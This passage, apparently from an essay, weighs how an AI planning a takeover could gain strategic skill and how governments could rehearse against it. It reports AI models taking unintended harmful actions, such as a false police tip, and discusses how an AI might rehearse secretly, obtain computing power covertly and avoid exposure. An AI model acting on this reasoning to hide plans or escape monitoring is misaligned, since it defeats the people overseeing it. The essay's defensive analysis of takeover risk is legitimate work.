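Rare events are the hardest to learn from in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting surprises such as revolutions, according to the magazine Prospect. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. An AI takeover would also be unprecedented, so a planner could not check forecasts of one against earlier cases.

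Wide deployment offers a third kind of experience. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how to negotiate a pay rise and 1% come back to report what happened. That would be 10,000 results, more than any human negotiator sees in a lifetime. But they would all concern pay rises, and the chatbot would learn from them only if its developer used them in training. An AI could become persuasive in everyday situations this way long before it learned anything about statecraft.

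### Why real attempts are slow and easy to notice

An AI could also practise in the real world. If each attempt to influence a town council takes six months to show results, twenty attempts in a row take ten years. Running them in twenty towns at once would save time, but more people could compare what they had seen. Each attempt also changes the people involved, so the next one doesn't start from the same position.

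If each attempt has a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that 100 independent attempts all go unnoticed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 500 attempts it is under 1%. Exposure can also end the practice. In October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use. These included giving police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and submitting incomplete visa applications on a government website. In response, Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet. Real mistakes can therefore be noticed and lead to tighter controls, though nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed.

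| Source of skill | How soon results arrive | Who could notice a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| History | Already known | Nobody |
| Scored forecasts | Days to years | Nobody, unless published |
| Wide deployment | Minutes to months | Users and the developer |
| Real attempts | Months to years | The targets |
| Rehearsal | Seconds to hours | Whoever monitors the computers |

Rehearsal matters to the takeover argument because it is the only one of these in which a planner can try a new move against an opponent, fail and start again without the opponent finding out. Others could still detect the rehearsal, because millions of practice games would take a lot of computing power, and an AI without permission to run them would have to obtain that power secretly. The AI could imagine a few exchanges within its own reasoning using very little computing power, but that is closer to ordinary planning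 than to the practice that made AlphaZero superhuman.

### Governments can rehearse too

Governments already use language models in wargames, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If governments and an AI planning a takeover rehearse with similar models, neither side gains an advantage from rehearsal alone. Governments also have resources that a secretive AI would lack, such as confidential records of past negotiations and officials who can play themselves.

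Rehearsal would heavily favour the AI planner if it ran on a much stronger model than any government could use, or had far more computing power. Slow institutions could give it the same advantage even if both sides had equal technology. Kapoor and colleagues argue that organisational change, more than progress in AI, limits how quickly society adapts. A ministry would gain little from a good simulator if it needed two years to change its emergency procedures.

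Governments might also become easier to simulate by relying on AI advice. Alexander expects institutions to hand over some of their strategic thinking to AI forecasters. If a defence ministry follows the advice of a commercial model, an AI with access to the same model could reproduce that advice almost exactly, instead of guessing how a group of officials would reason. The program that beat KataGo had similar access to its opponent. A cabinet that argues with its advisers and sometimes overrules them would be harder to practise against.

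Defenders have a harder task in one respect, because they must prepare for plans they haven't thought of, while an attacker needs only one that works. But a government can hold real drills in the open, while an AI that has to keep its plan secret can't hold one with the people it intends to surprise. Officials can practise running a ministry without its AI systems or shutting down a data centre, and correct any out-of-date phone numbers they find.
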